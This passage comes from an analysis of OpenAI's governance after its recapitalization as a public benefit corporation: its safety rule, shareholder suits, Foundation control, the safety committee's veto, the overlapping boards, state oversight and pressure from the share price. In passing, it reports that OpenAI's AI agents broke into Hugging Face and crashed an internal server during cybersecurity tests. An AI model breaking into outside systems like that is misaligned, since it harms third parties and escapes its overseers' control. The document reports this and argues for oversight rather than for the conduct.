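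Suppose, for example, that a state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies pay for outside safety tests, and OpenAI has to decide whether to lobby against it. Article III covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which seems to include a bill about testing OpenAI's models. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the rule slightly more broadly, as covering issues related to the enterprise "and its technology". But the memorandum describes the SSC's work as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", which does not include lobbying. On this narrow reading, the directors could oppose the bill largely because compliance would be expensive. Not For Private Gain's regret about lobbying suggests that the group does not rely on the broad reading.

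Product design is at least as hard. Suppose engineers find a setting that makes ChatGPT slightly more flattering. People spend more time with it and renew more subscriptions, but some lonely or unwell users come to depend on it. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from the development and deployment of AI, which suggests that California's attorney general was thinking about harm from everyday use as well as catastrophes. It would be very hard to present a feature known to increase self-harm among teenagers as a purely commercial matter, but a more flattering tone for adults could be classed as either a commercial matter or a safety one.

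The question also applies to military work. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. Such a contract brings in revenue, but it also determines who can use a powerful model and for what.

Another gap is that the mission-only duty in Article III falls on the board, but directors do not make most safety decisions. In the weeks before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, employees made safety decisions at every step, including how to supervise the model and how soon to restart. Staff should follow the board's priorities, but Article III does not expressly require an engineer with a deadline to disregard the cost of a delay.

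### Who may sue over the balance

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue over the balance only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the PBC's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning shares with a market value of at least $2 million that day is also enough.

For a company worth $1.25 trillion, 2% is $25 billion. Very few holders own enough to bring a case alone. Besides the Foundation, the obvious one is Microsoft, which owned about 27% at the recapitalization. An employee with $10 million in stock could sue under this section only by joining with others who owned nearly $25 billion more.

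After a listing, the same employee could sue alone. The threshold would drop from $25 billion to $2 million, which 200 shareholders with $10,000 each could reach together. A listing would therefore let many more people challenge the board in court, in addition to creating the stock market pressure that Altman said OpenAI would withstand.

Some of the new shareholders could sue on the mission's behalf. A charity or a pension fund could buy $2 million of stock and accuse the directors of neglecting humanity for the sake of profit. This would be a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so the charity or fund would generally need to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. But most people buy shares to make money, so more of the new potential plaintiffs would probably complain that OpenAI had given up too much profit. Both kinds of case would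 face the same test, which is lenient toward directors. Listing therefore makes these cases much easier to bring without improving their chance of success, although even a losing case can bring embarrassing documents to light.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but members of the public who own no stock cannot sue under this section to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit or is affected by its conduct. The attorneys general have their own powers, which come mainly from their authority over the Foundation as a charity.

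Shareholders have rarely used their right to enforce a PBC's public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain (2025), a May letter to the attorneys general, no reported case had enforced one since Delaware passed the law more than a decade earlier.

The limits in section 367 may not apply to the safety rule, because they cover suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and Article III replaces balancing with a duty to consider only the mission. A shareholder who accused directors of weighing profit in a safety decision could argue that the section's minimum shareholding did not apply. Section 365's protection from damages also concerns failures to balance, so directors who knowingly broke the safety rule might be more exposed than directors who balanced badly. No court has tested either argument. If both are right, the safety rule is much easier to enforce than the balancing requirement.

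### How much the PBC form changes

Many legal scholars doubt that the balancing duty has much effect. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) expects PBCs to enjoy a good reputation while still putting shareholders first, at least until courts define the balance. Greg Curtis runs the nonprofit that owns most of the shares in Patagonia, a clothing company and one of the best-known PBCs. Even he told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely". He worries that boards can appeal to several competing aims at once and then report on their own success.

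A chapter on AI companies in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's may be poorly suited to ensuring safety. It predates the recapitalization and so does not consider the safety rule, but its argument about pressure still applies. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, the chapter treats employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission. If the law lets directors choose between profit and the mission, the people with the most influence over the board will tend to get their way, even if the law does not favour profit.

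The May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain called the ordinary PBC duty "toothless". Its signatories included Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book encouraging companies to become PBCs. The letter also argued that even if a nonprofit can replace a PBC's directors, the new directors inherit the same duty to balance, and might conclude that it requires them to choose profit, just as their predecessors did.

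That argument seems too pessimistic about what the law requires. Under the lenient test, directors who favour the mission will nearly always have acted lawfully, so a new board could reverse the old one's choice without much legal risk. Fried and Reiter worry instead about investors, because they think OpenAI's directors have so much discretion that they could seriously harm shareholders and also fail to advance the mission. Both sides agree that the duty to balance will rarely constrain directors, but they disagree about what directors will do.

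A more hopeful case for the PBC rests on what a company writes into its certificate. In Tech Policy Press, Dorff and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer urged OpenAI to use the certificate to spell out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, which would make the commitments "public and durable". OpenAI did much less than that, but the safety rule in Article III shows that the approach can work. The rule is specific and public, and directors who ignore it are breaking a rule rather than striking a debatable balance. OpenAI could have made Altman's promise a legal duty by extending the same wording to every decision.

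Others would change what courts examine. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published when Musk lost his case, argued that "corporate form, on its own, will not save us" and proposed a "social business judgment standard". Courts already check whether a board took its job seriously when it sold the company or dismissed the chief executive, and under the proposal they would do the same for major decisions about AI. A board would then find it harder to pass the test after a hurried discussion. The standard would not set how much profit the board must give up, and a careful board could still choose the share price.

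### What an interview binds OpenAI to

Altman's remarks to Vanity Fair do not change any of these duties. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something, and nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for saying that the mission comes first. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when someone reasonably relied on it and lost out, but they look for one that is clear and definite. "We are going to put the mission first" leaves open what OpenAI would do, when, and for whom.

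Altman also cannot decide for the board through a statement to a magazine. He is one of several directors, and the others have to use their own judgment when a conflict arises. To bind them to the promise, OpenAI would have to amend its certificate.

OpenAI's Charter has less legal force than it appears to. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project would bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate, and it is not. The Charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a duty could bind anyone. Latsonas compares it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case in which a businessman secretly took a valuable new lease for himself. The court held that he should have told his partner and let him share in it. That duty was owed to a known person and concerned a particular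 deal, while a duty to humanity as a whole has neither feature.

The interview could matter under securities law, which forbids companies to mislead people who trade their shares. If a statement about the future turns out to be wrong, investors alleging fraud would still have to show, for example, that the speaker did not mean it or knew facts that made it misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss vague corporate optimism as "puffery", meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

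Securities law is an odd way to enforce this promise because it compensates investors for losses. If OpenAI broke its word by choosing profit over the mission, its shares might well go up, and shareholders would have no losses to claim. They would have a case only if the broken promise later cost them money. For example, OpenAI might tell investors that safety came first while executives were cutting tests to meet a launch date, and the stock might crash after an accident. Shareholders could then argue that OpenAI had misled them. People harmed by the accident could not make that argument unless they had also bought shares.

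### The same sentence in a prospectus

A prospectus has much more legal weight than an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue over an important false statement or omission in the document that a company files to sell its shares, often without proving that the company meant to deceive them. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to describe every serious risk, including the risk that its share price will fall because its directors put the mission ahead of profit.

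In that setting, Altman's promise serves as a warning to buyers and mainly protects OpenAI from claims by disappointed investors. A 1995 federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover IPOs, but courts have developed a similar principle that does.

The law already requires part of what Altman promised when he said he would "remind investors", though the required reminder is weaker. A PBC must state that it is one in every notice of a stockholders' meeting, and prominently on any stock certificate it issues. At least every two years, it must also report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish such a report every year.

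The wording of the risk warning will show how much more OpenAI is willing to commit to. OpenAI's lawyers will almost certainly prefer something like "We may make decisions that reduce our profits", which warns investors but leaves the directors free to choose profit every time. "We will put the mission first whenever it conflicts with our profits" is closer to what Altman told Vanity Fair, and investors could use it against the company if it turned out to be misleading and lost them money.

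## Who could make OpenAI keep the promise?

The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors if those directors put the share price first. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court. Shareholders also have some power over the directors, but they are more likely to use it against Altman's promise than to enforce it. Only the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group's board applies to every kind of decision the promise covers. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, which they would have to discipline.

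### The Foundation's Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which nobody else owns. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as it holds this stock, and it can remove them without other shareholders' votes. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation "can replace directors at any time".

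*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in the company and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations, and they meant this as a warning to investors. It is good news for anyone who cares more about the mission than about the share price, because the Foundation can sell shares to pay for its charitable work without losing control.

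While it holds the Class N stock, the Foundation must also give written approval before OpenAI Group can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the safety rule;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock with a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
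- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

OpenAI Group cannot rewrite its mission or strip the Foundation of its rights without the Foundation's consent. But it does not need consent for ordinary business decisions, such as raising prices, selling advertising or lobbying against a bill. If the Foundation objects to one of these, its main remedy is to remove the directors responsible, or threaten to.

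Removal isn't automatic. The Foundation's board would have to decide that the Group's directors were failing the mission. The failure could concern any subject, because the board's own duty to further the mission extends beyond safety. For example, the board could dismiss directors who kept choosing profit over wide access to AI, even if they had balanced the competing interests lawfully. This is the only power in OpenAI's structure that could enforce all of Altman's promise.

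The Foundation is also free to give up the Class N stock. The agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, and under Delaware's default rules the ordinary shareholders would then elect the company's directors. The Foundation's directors would have to justify the step as good for the mission, and they might argue that investors would pay a lot for it and that the money would do a great deal of good. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 offered the nonprofit a similar exchange, in which it would have given up control for shares and charitable work. The attorneys general could contest such a deal in court.

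Dismissing Altman has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness in his lawsuit. Under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive, whereas previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Group now has eight non-employee directors, so six must agree, and any three can keep Altman in his job.

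The Foundation could get around this by first replacing some of the Group's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But everyone would then see the dismissal coming, and in 2023 Altman's supporters reversed a surprise dismissal in only five days.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules about dangerous capabilities, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene.

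Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the SSC can require extra safeguards or halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If OpenAI's tests placed a new model's hacking ability just below the level that calls for stronger protections, the framework would allow its release, but the committee could still block it because it doubted the tests. Without this power, the company could keep the committee from intervening by choosing lenient thresholds, since its own staff write the framework and run many of the tests.

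The agreement also required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The Group had to send this contract to California's attorney general, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked for the wording of both.

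The SSC's veto is the most practical safeguard. The committee can stop a single decision before it does harm, without dismissing anybody. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. But it has no say over prices or advertising unless they raise a safety issue.

Even on safety, its members can object only to what they know about. Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. But an engineer's decision to resume a risky test may never reach the board, and part-time directors are unlikely to discover it on their own.

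The Foundation's directors seem to have little help overseeing the company. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this, although it had hired people to make grants. OpenAI had announced a chief financial officer and a director of operations for the Foundation, and a search for an executive director. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a narrower question, about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, but his description is still worrying because he chairs the body that oversees the company's safety decisions.

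The Foundation could probably remedy the shortage by insisting that OpenAI Group provide staff for the SSC. Under the California agreement, the Group must give the Foundation employees, AI models and other resources free of charge, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. But the Foundation would do better to hire outsiders with its own money, because employees on loan from the Group would be checking their own managers' work.

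The committee gained an expert in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

Christiano is unlikely to be a rubber stamp. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk over three years that humans catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also thinks outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself is difficult to judge by that standard, because its powers are partly secret and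 the public learned of its two formal requests only through a lawsuit.

### The shareholders' two-thirds vote

The Foundation has the exclusive power to appoint directors, but not to remove them. The agreement with the California Attorney General gives it the "sole power" over appointments but only "the power" over removals, and the Delaware Department of Justice makes the same distinction. Not For Private Gain, citing Article V of the Group's certificate, explains that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

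The Group has nine directors, so shareholders could remove three of them in a year. They could do this to punish directors for putting the mission first, and perhaps frighten the others, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Removing even one director against the Foundation's wishes would be very difficult. If the Foundation opposes the removal with 26% of the votes, the other shareholders have 74% and need 66.7%, so about 90% of their votes must favour removal. This assumes that every share has one vote and that removal requires two-thirds of all votes, including those not cast.

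| Foundation's stake | Portion of the other votes needed | Further votes, out of the total, that would block removal |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | just over 7% |
| 20% | 83% | just over 13% |
| 10% | 74% | just over 23% |
| none | 67% | just over 33% |

Microsoft held roughly 27% when OpenAI completed the recapitalization, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. With those stakes, if the Foundation objected to removing a director, nobody could do it unless Microsoft agreed. Even if the Foundation and Microsoft each fell to 20%, everyone else would have 60% of the votes, which is still too few.

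The real figures may differ somewhat because OpenAI Group has several classes of shares, which can carry different numbers of votes. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, the latter in several series.

The 26% figure, which Stokel-Walker still gave in November 2026, is also a year old and dates from the closing of the recapitalization. Whenever OpenAI Group sells new shares, the Foundation's percentage falls unless the Foundation buys enough of them. Issuing 10% more shares would reduce a 26% stake to 23.6%, and issuing 30% more would reduce it to 20%. The Foundation's stake is therefore probably somewhat below 26% now.

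Reports of the stake's value do not show what percentage of OpenAI the Foundation owns, because a stake can gain value while shrinking as a percentage if the company's valuation rises fast enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with the rest of the $167 billion in rights to further shares. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain was putting the stake at close to $200 billion.

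### Nearly the same people on both boards

At the recapitalization, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also joined the Group's board. In July 2026, the Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the agreement's first year, counted eleven Foundation directors, only two of whom were not on the Group's board.

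| Directors of both | Foundation directors who only observe the Group's board |
|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

Suppose the Group's board decides to put advertisements in ChatGPT's answers about health, mainly to lift a falling share price. Nobody thinks the advertisements are dangerous, so the SSC does not intervene. The Foundation's board must then consider whether the decision betrayed the mission and whether to replace the people who made it. If it votes by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need four more votes to condemn the decision, and all four must come from directors who also sit on the Group's board and probably supported it.

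Not For Private Gain regards this as the main weakness of the Foundation's control. If the shared directors are loyal first to the company, the group argues, the power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission and would mainly protect the directors themselves from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers of this kind to fend off a takeover by Musk. A defence against Musk could also protect the mission, so the origin of these powers is weak evidence of how the directors will use them.

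The overlap can matter even if the directors aren't greedy. They spend much of their time on OpenAI Group's products, rivals and finances, and can easily come to see the company's success as the mission's success. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the final settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals.

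Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner, and D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Not all of these ties favour a higher share price, since customers would rather pay less, but a customer waiting for a new model has a reason to dislike delays. The California agreement requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the board decides who qualifies.

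OpenAI replies that it shares directors so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". There is a reasonable case for this, since two separate boards could give executives contradictory instructions or spend months fighting over who had the final word. A separate Foundation board might also know too little about the company to oversee it well, while a shared director hears about a problem as soon as the Group's board does.

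But the Foundation's directors can stay informed about the Group without voting on its decisions. Kolter attends the Group's meetings and receives its papers as a non-voting observer, and OpenAI has given Christiano an observer's seat too. If this works for two directors, it should work for four or five more. The need for well-informed overseers therefore doesn't justify giving the two boards nearly the same voting members. Separate boards might give contradictory instructions, but the Foundation can restrain the Group only if the boards sometimes disagree, so some fragmentation is unavoidable.

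OpenAI's other safeguard is yearly training for the shared directors. The Group's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, so a company officer helps train the people who oversee the company. The training may remind directors which interests to weigh in which meeting, but it can hardly give them a fresh view of a decision they made the week before. Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. That would probably help more, because the directors would then have a lawyer present whose only client is the Foundation.

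The overlap between the two boards does less damage on safety than on other subjects, because the directors' legal duties on both boards agree about safety, although their sympathies may still conflict. Their duties differ on prices, access and advertising, which are the subjects on which Altman's promise goes beyond the law. The promise therefore depends most on the Foundation for these subjects, and the Foundation is also least independent on them.

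OpenAI had until 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, to add a second director who serves only the Foundation, and it met that deadline when Christiano joined on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, accepts that his appointment satisfied the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum".

In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that at least one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the Group's board. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way at first, because it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a looser condition, that at least two Foundation directors not be on the Group's board. Christiano's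 appointment clearly meets that condition.

Choosing a newcomer meant that no shared director had to give up a seat on the Group's board. With the two appointments in July, the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine over the year. They still made up 82% of the Foundation's board, down from 88%.

### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can oversee the Foundation if it fails to oversee the company. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case this means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Both can therefore act for members of the public who have no right to sue.

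The agreement with the California Attorney General gives his office regular access to OpenAI. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The meetings are private, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the office questions OpenAI.

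The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the Group's mission;
- a change to the Group's certificate that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

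If investors persuaded OpenAI Group to propose weaker Class N rights, for example, the Foundation would have to send the attorney general all the important facts before agreeing. The 21 days would not start until the notice was complete. The attorney general could hire outside experts and charge the Foundation for them. He could not veto the change, so to stop it he would have to persuade the Foundation to refuse or ask a court to intervene.

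Three weeks is a short time for a decision this large. Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year, with help from an outside law firm and a financial adviser. An attorney general who received a surprise notice would probably have to sue before finishing an investigation. The regular meetings should make such surprises less likely.

California can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. The state relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all its other rights, so it could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled it.

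The attorneys general can sue over the Foundation's conduct as well as the written terms. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The second failure would be hard to prove without records of what the committee knew and why it agreed to the release. The group thinks state oversight is narrower than before 2025, because the nonprofit itself controls less of the business, but perhaps more active, because the meetings and reports are now compulsory.

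California appears to be using its powers. Aguilar and Bracy write that, in response to their coalition's request for public records, the attorney general's office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. In September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the office announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

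The attorneys general have much less control over commercial decisions. They supervise the charity, and they reach OpenAI Group mainly through it. If the Group chose advertising revenue over the mission, the attorneys general would have to show that the Foundation's directors breached their duties by tolerating it. A court would be reluctant to treat a disagreement about business as a breach.

Politics may also make them cautious. Both are elected officials, and their successors may have other priorities. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs about the jobs, tax revenue and "over a billion dollars" of yearly economic benefit OpenAI brings the state. California would lose some of that if OpenAI moved. OpenAI has promised to keep both headquarters in the state unless doing so conflicts with the mission or with the directors' legal duties. The possibility of a move gives OpenAI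 some bargaining power in any dispute, though it has not prevented the state from investigating.

### Which powers would survive an IPO?

An IPO would not by itself cancel any of these powers, but it could weaken some of them.

| Power | After an IPO |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes directors and approves key changes | Unchanged, unless the Foundation agrees to alter the Class N stock or gives it up |
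| The SSC can halt a release | Unchanged, unless the Foundation alters the committee's authority or agrees with the Group to amend their contract |
| Shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote | The rule can stay the same, but the Foundation's share of the votes falls as the Group sells new stock |
| The attorneys general supervise the Foundation and enforce the agreements | Unchanged, because these powers do not depend on who owns the Group's ordinary shares |

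The greatest risk to the first two powers probably comes just before the listing. Companies usually rewrite their certificate and bylaws for an IPO, and the banks selling the shares may press for terms that investors like. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to weaken the Class N rights, and California would get its 21 days' notice. OpenAI must also tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. Altman's assurance to Vanity Fair that a nonprofit will still govern OpenAI is much less specific than the confirmation the group requested.

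Shareholders might find it harder to remove directors after an IPO, even though the Foundation's percentage would fall. Many small investors never vote. If the two-thirds requirement counts all shares, as Delaware's ordinary rule for removing directors does, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director. If the Foundation held 20% and opposed a removal, it would fail if holders of just over 13% of the shares didn't vote, even if everyone else supported it. An activist fund could still buy a stake and campaign publicly against directors who gave up too much profit, which might influence the board even if the fund never won a vote.

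A listing would also bring in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its governance. The SEC can require an accurate account of who controls the company, though it cannot make OpenAI put the mission first. Companies going public generally have to file their certificate, bylaws and most important contracts with the prospectus. If the contract with the SSC is among them, the public will finally be able to read what the committee can veto.

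## Who gains if OpenAI's share price rises?

Nearly everyone with influence over OpenAI gains when its share price rises. The company can raise money more cheaply, its employees and investors become richer, and the Foundation has more to spend on its mission. Altman owns no shares directly, but he has other reasons to care about the price.

### The company sells shares to pay for computing

OpenAI spends far more than it earns and covers much of the difference by selling new shares. Each sale dilutes the existing shareholders, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company. At a higher share price, OpenAI can raise the same sum with less dilution, or more money with the same dilution.

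OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. On that measure, OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. The adjusted figure leaves out the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which cost another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the figure the Financial Times reported.

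Most of the future spending is on computing power, and estimates of the bill vary. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion, but a July presentation gave $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), also from July, gave $750 billion by 2030.

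*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the market newsletter AIStockWire, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The tally counts contracts at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits, so OpenAI may end up paying less. OpenAI reported that its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September. At that pace, $730 billion is nearly 15 years of revenue. OpenAI is counting on its revenue to grow a great deal before most of these payments are due.

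Suppose OpenAI raises $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money. The table compares this with a sale at half the valuation.

| Valuation | Part of the company sold to raise $20 billion | Money raised by selling 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 1.6% | $20 billion |
| $625 billion | 3.2% | $10 billion |

A shareholder who owned 10% before the sale would own 9.84% after it at the higher valuation and 9.68% at the lower one, a difference too small to make many people abandon a mission.

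The difference grows with the sum OpenAI needs. Stan reports that the July presentation projected OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. Selling new shares to raise all of that would give the buyers 18% of the company if its existing shares were worth $1.25 trillion, or 31% if they were worth $625 billion. In practice OpenAI already has some of the money, can borrow more, and would sell shares in several rounds at different prices. But a low price that lasted for years would dilute its existing shareholders' stakes much more than a low price during one small round.

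### The funding round that fell short

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

EconoTimes does not name its source, but its figures match those of a Financial Times investigation summarised in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Accounts of the original target differ slightly. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who said OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

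*OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that the valuation target had already come down by 25 October, when people familiar with the funding round were calling it an "opportunistic" bridge to the IPO. OpenAI gave investors until the following Friday to commit, and some chose to put in less, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had received $11 billion by 6 November. Six days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

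Landymore reports that investors were worried about how quickly OpenAI was using up cash and frustrated by how little they could see of its finances. In September, OpenAI had told them that its annualized revenue would be nearly $20 billion lower than it had indicated a month earlier. AI stocks were also falling, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its own IPO, so some of the investors' caution had little to do with OpenAI's conduct.

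OpenAI's share price had not fallen. The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was below the $1.4 trillion the company had hoped for, but still 47% above the $852 billion at which it had raised money in March. The lower valuation did little harm by itself, since raising $30 billion would have meant selling 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%. OpenAI lost more by giving up on raising another $10 billion.

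With "then it falls", Altman treats a lower share price as tolerable for a company. But a company that regularly sells shares also has to find buyers, and some may refuse to buy if they lose confidence, however large the discount.

OpenAI could withstand this disappointment because it had raised $122 billion in March, equal to about 11 quarters of adjusted operating losses at the latest rate, although cash spending differs from losses. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that the March money gave the company flexibility over when to list. She called the IPO "another fundraise". The same article says OpenAI had earlier signalled that it might wait until 2027 to get a higher price.

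### Employees are paid partly in shares

OpenAI's employees care about the share price because shares make up part of their pay. If OpenAI has promised an engineer a fixed number of shares, a fall in the price cuts her pay. If it has promised her shares worth a fixed number of dollars, it has to issue more shares when the price falls, which dilutes other shareholders. At half the price, OpenAI would have needed twice as many shares for the third quarter's $2.6 billion of awards.

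Until OpenAI lists, employees can sell their shares mainly in private sales that the company permits, such as the one in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. The valuation is now two and a half times as high, but the price of each share has risen less, because part of the increase comes from selling new shares to investors. This includes the $122 billion from March and the $20 billion OpenAI is now seeking. Shares worth $1 million in October 2025 would be worth about $2.1 million at the latest valuation, or somewhat less after counting new shares given to staff.

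A falling share price gives employees a reason to leave, and Anthropic can now offer them shares that trade on an exchange. In November 2023, the staff's threat to leave helped force OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman. If OpenAI gave up a profitable product for the mission and its shares fell by half, its directors would have to consider how many researchers would stay, including those who make its models safer.

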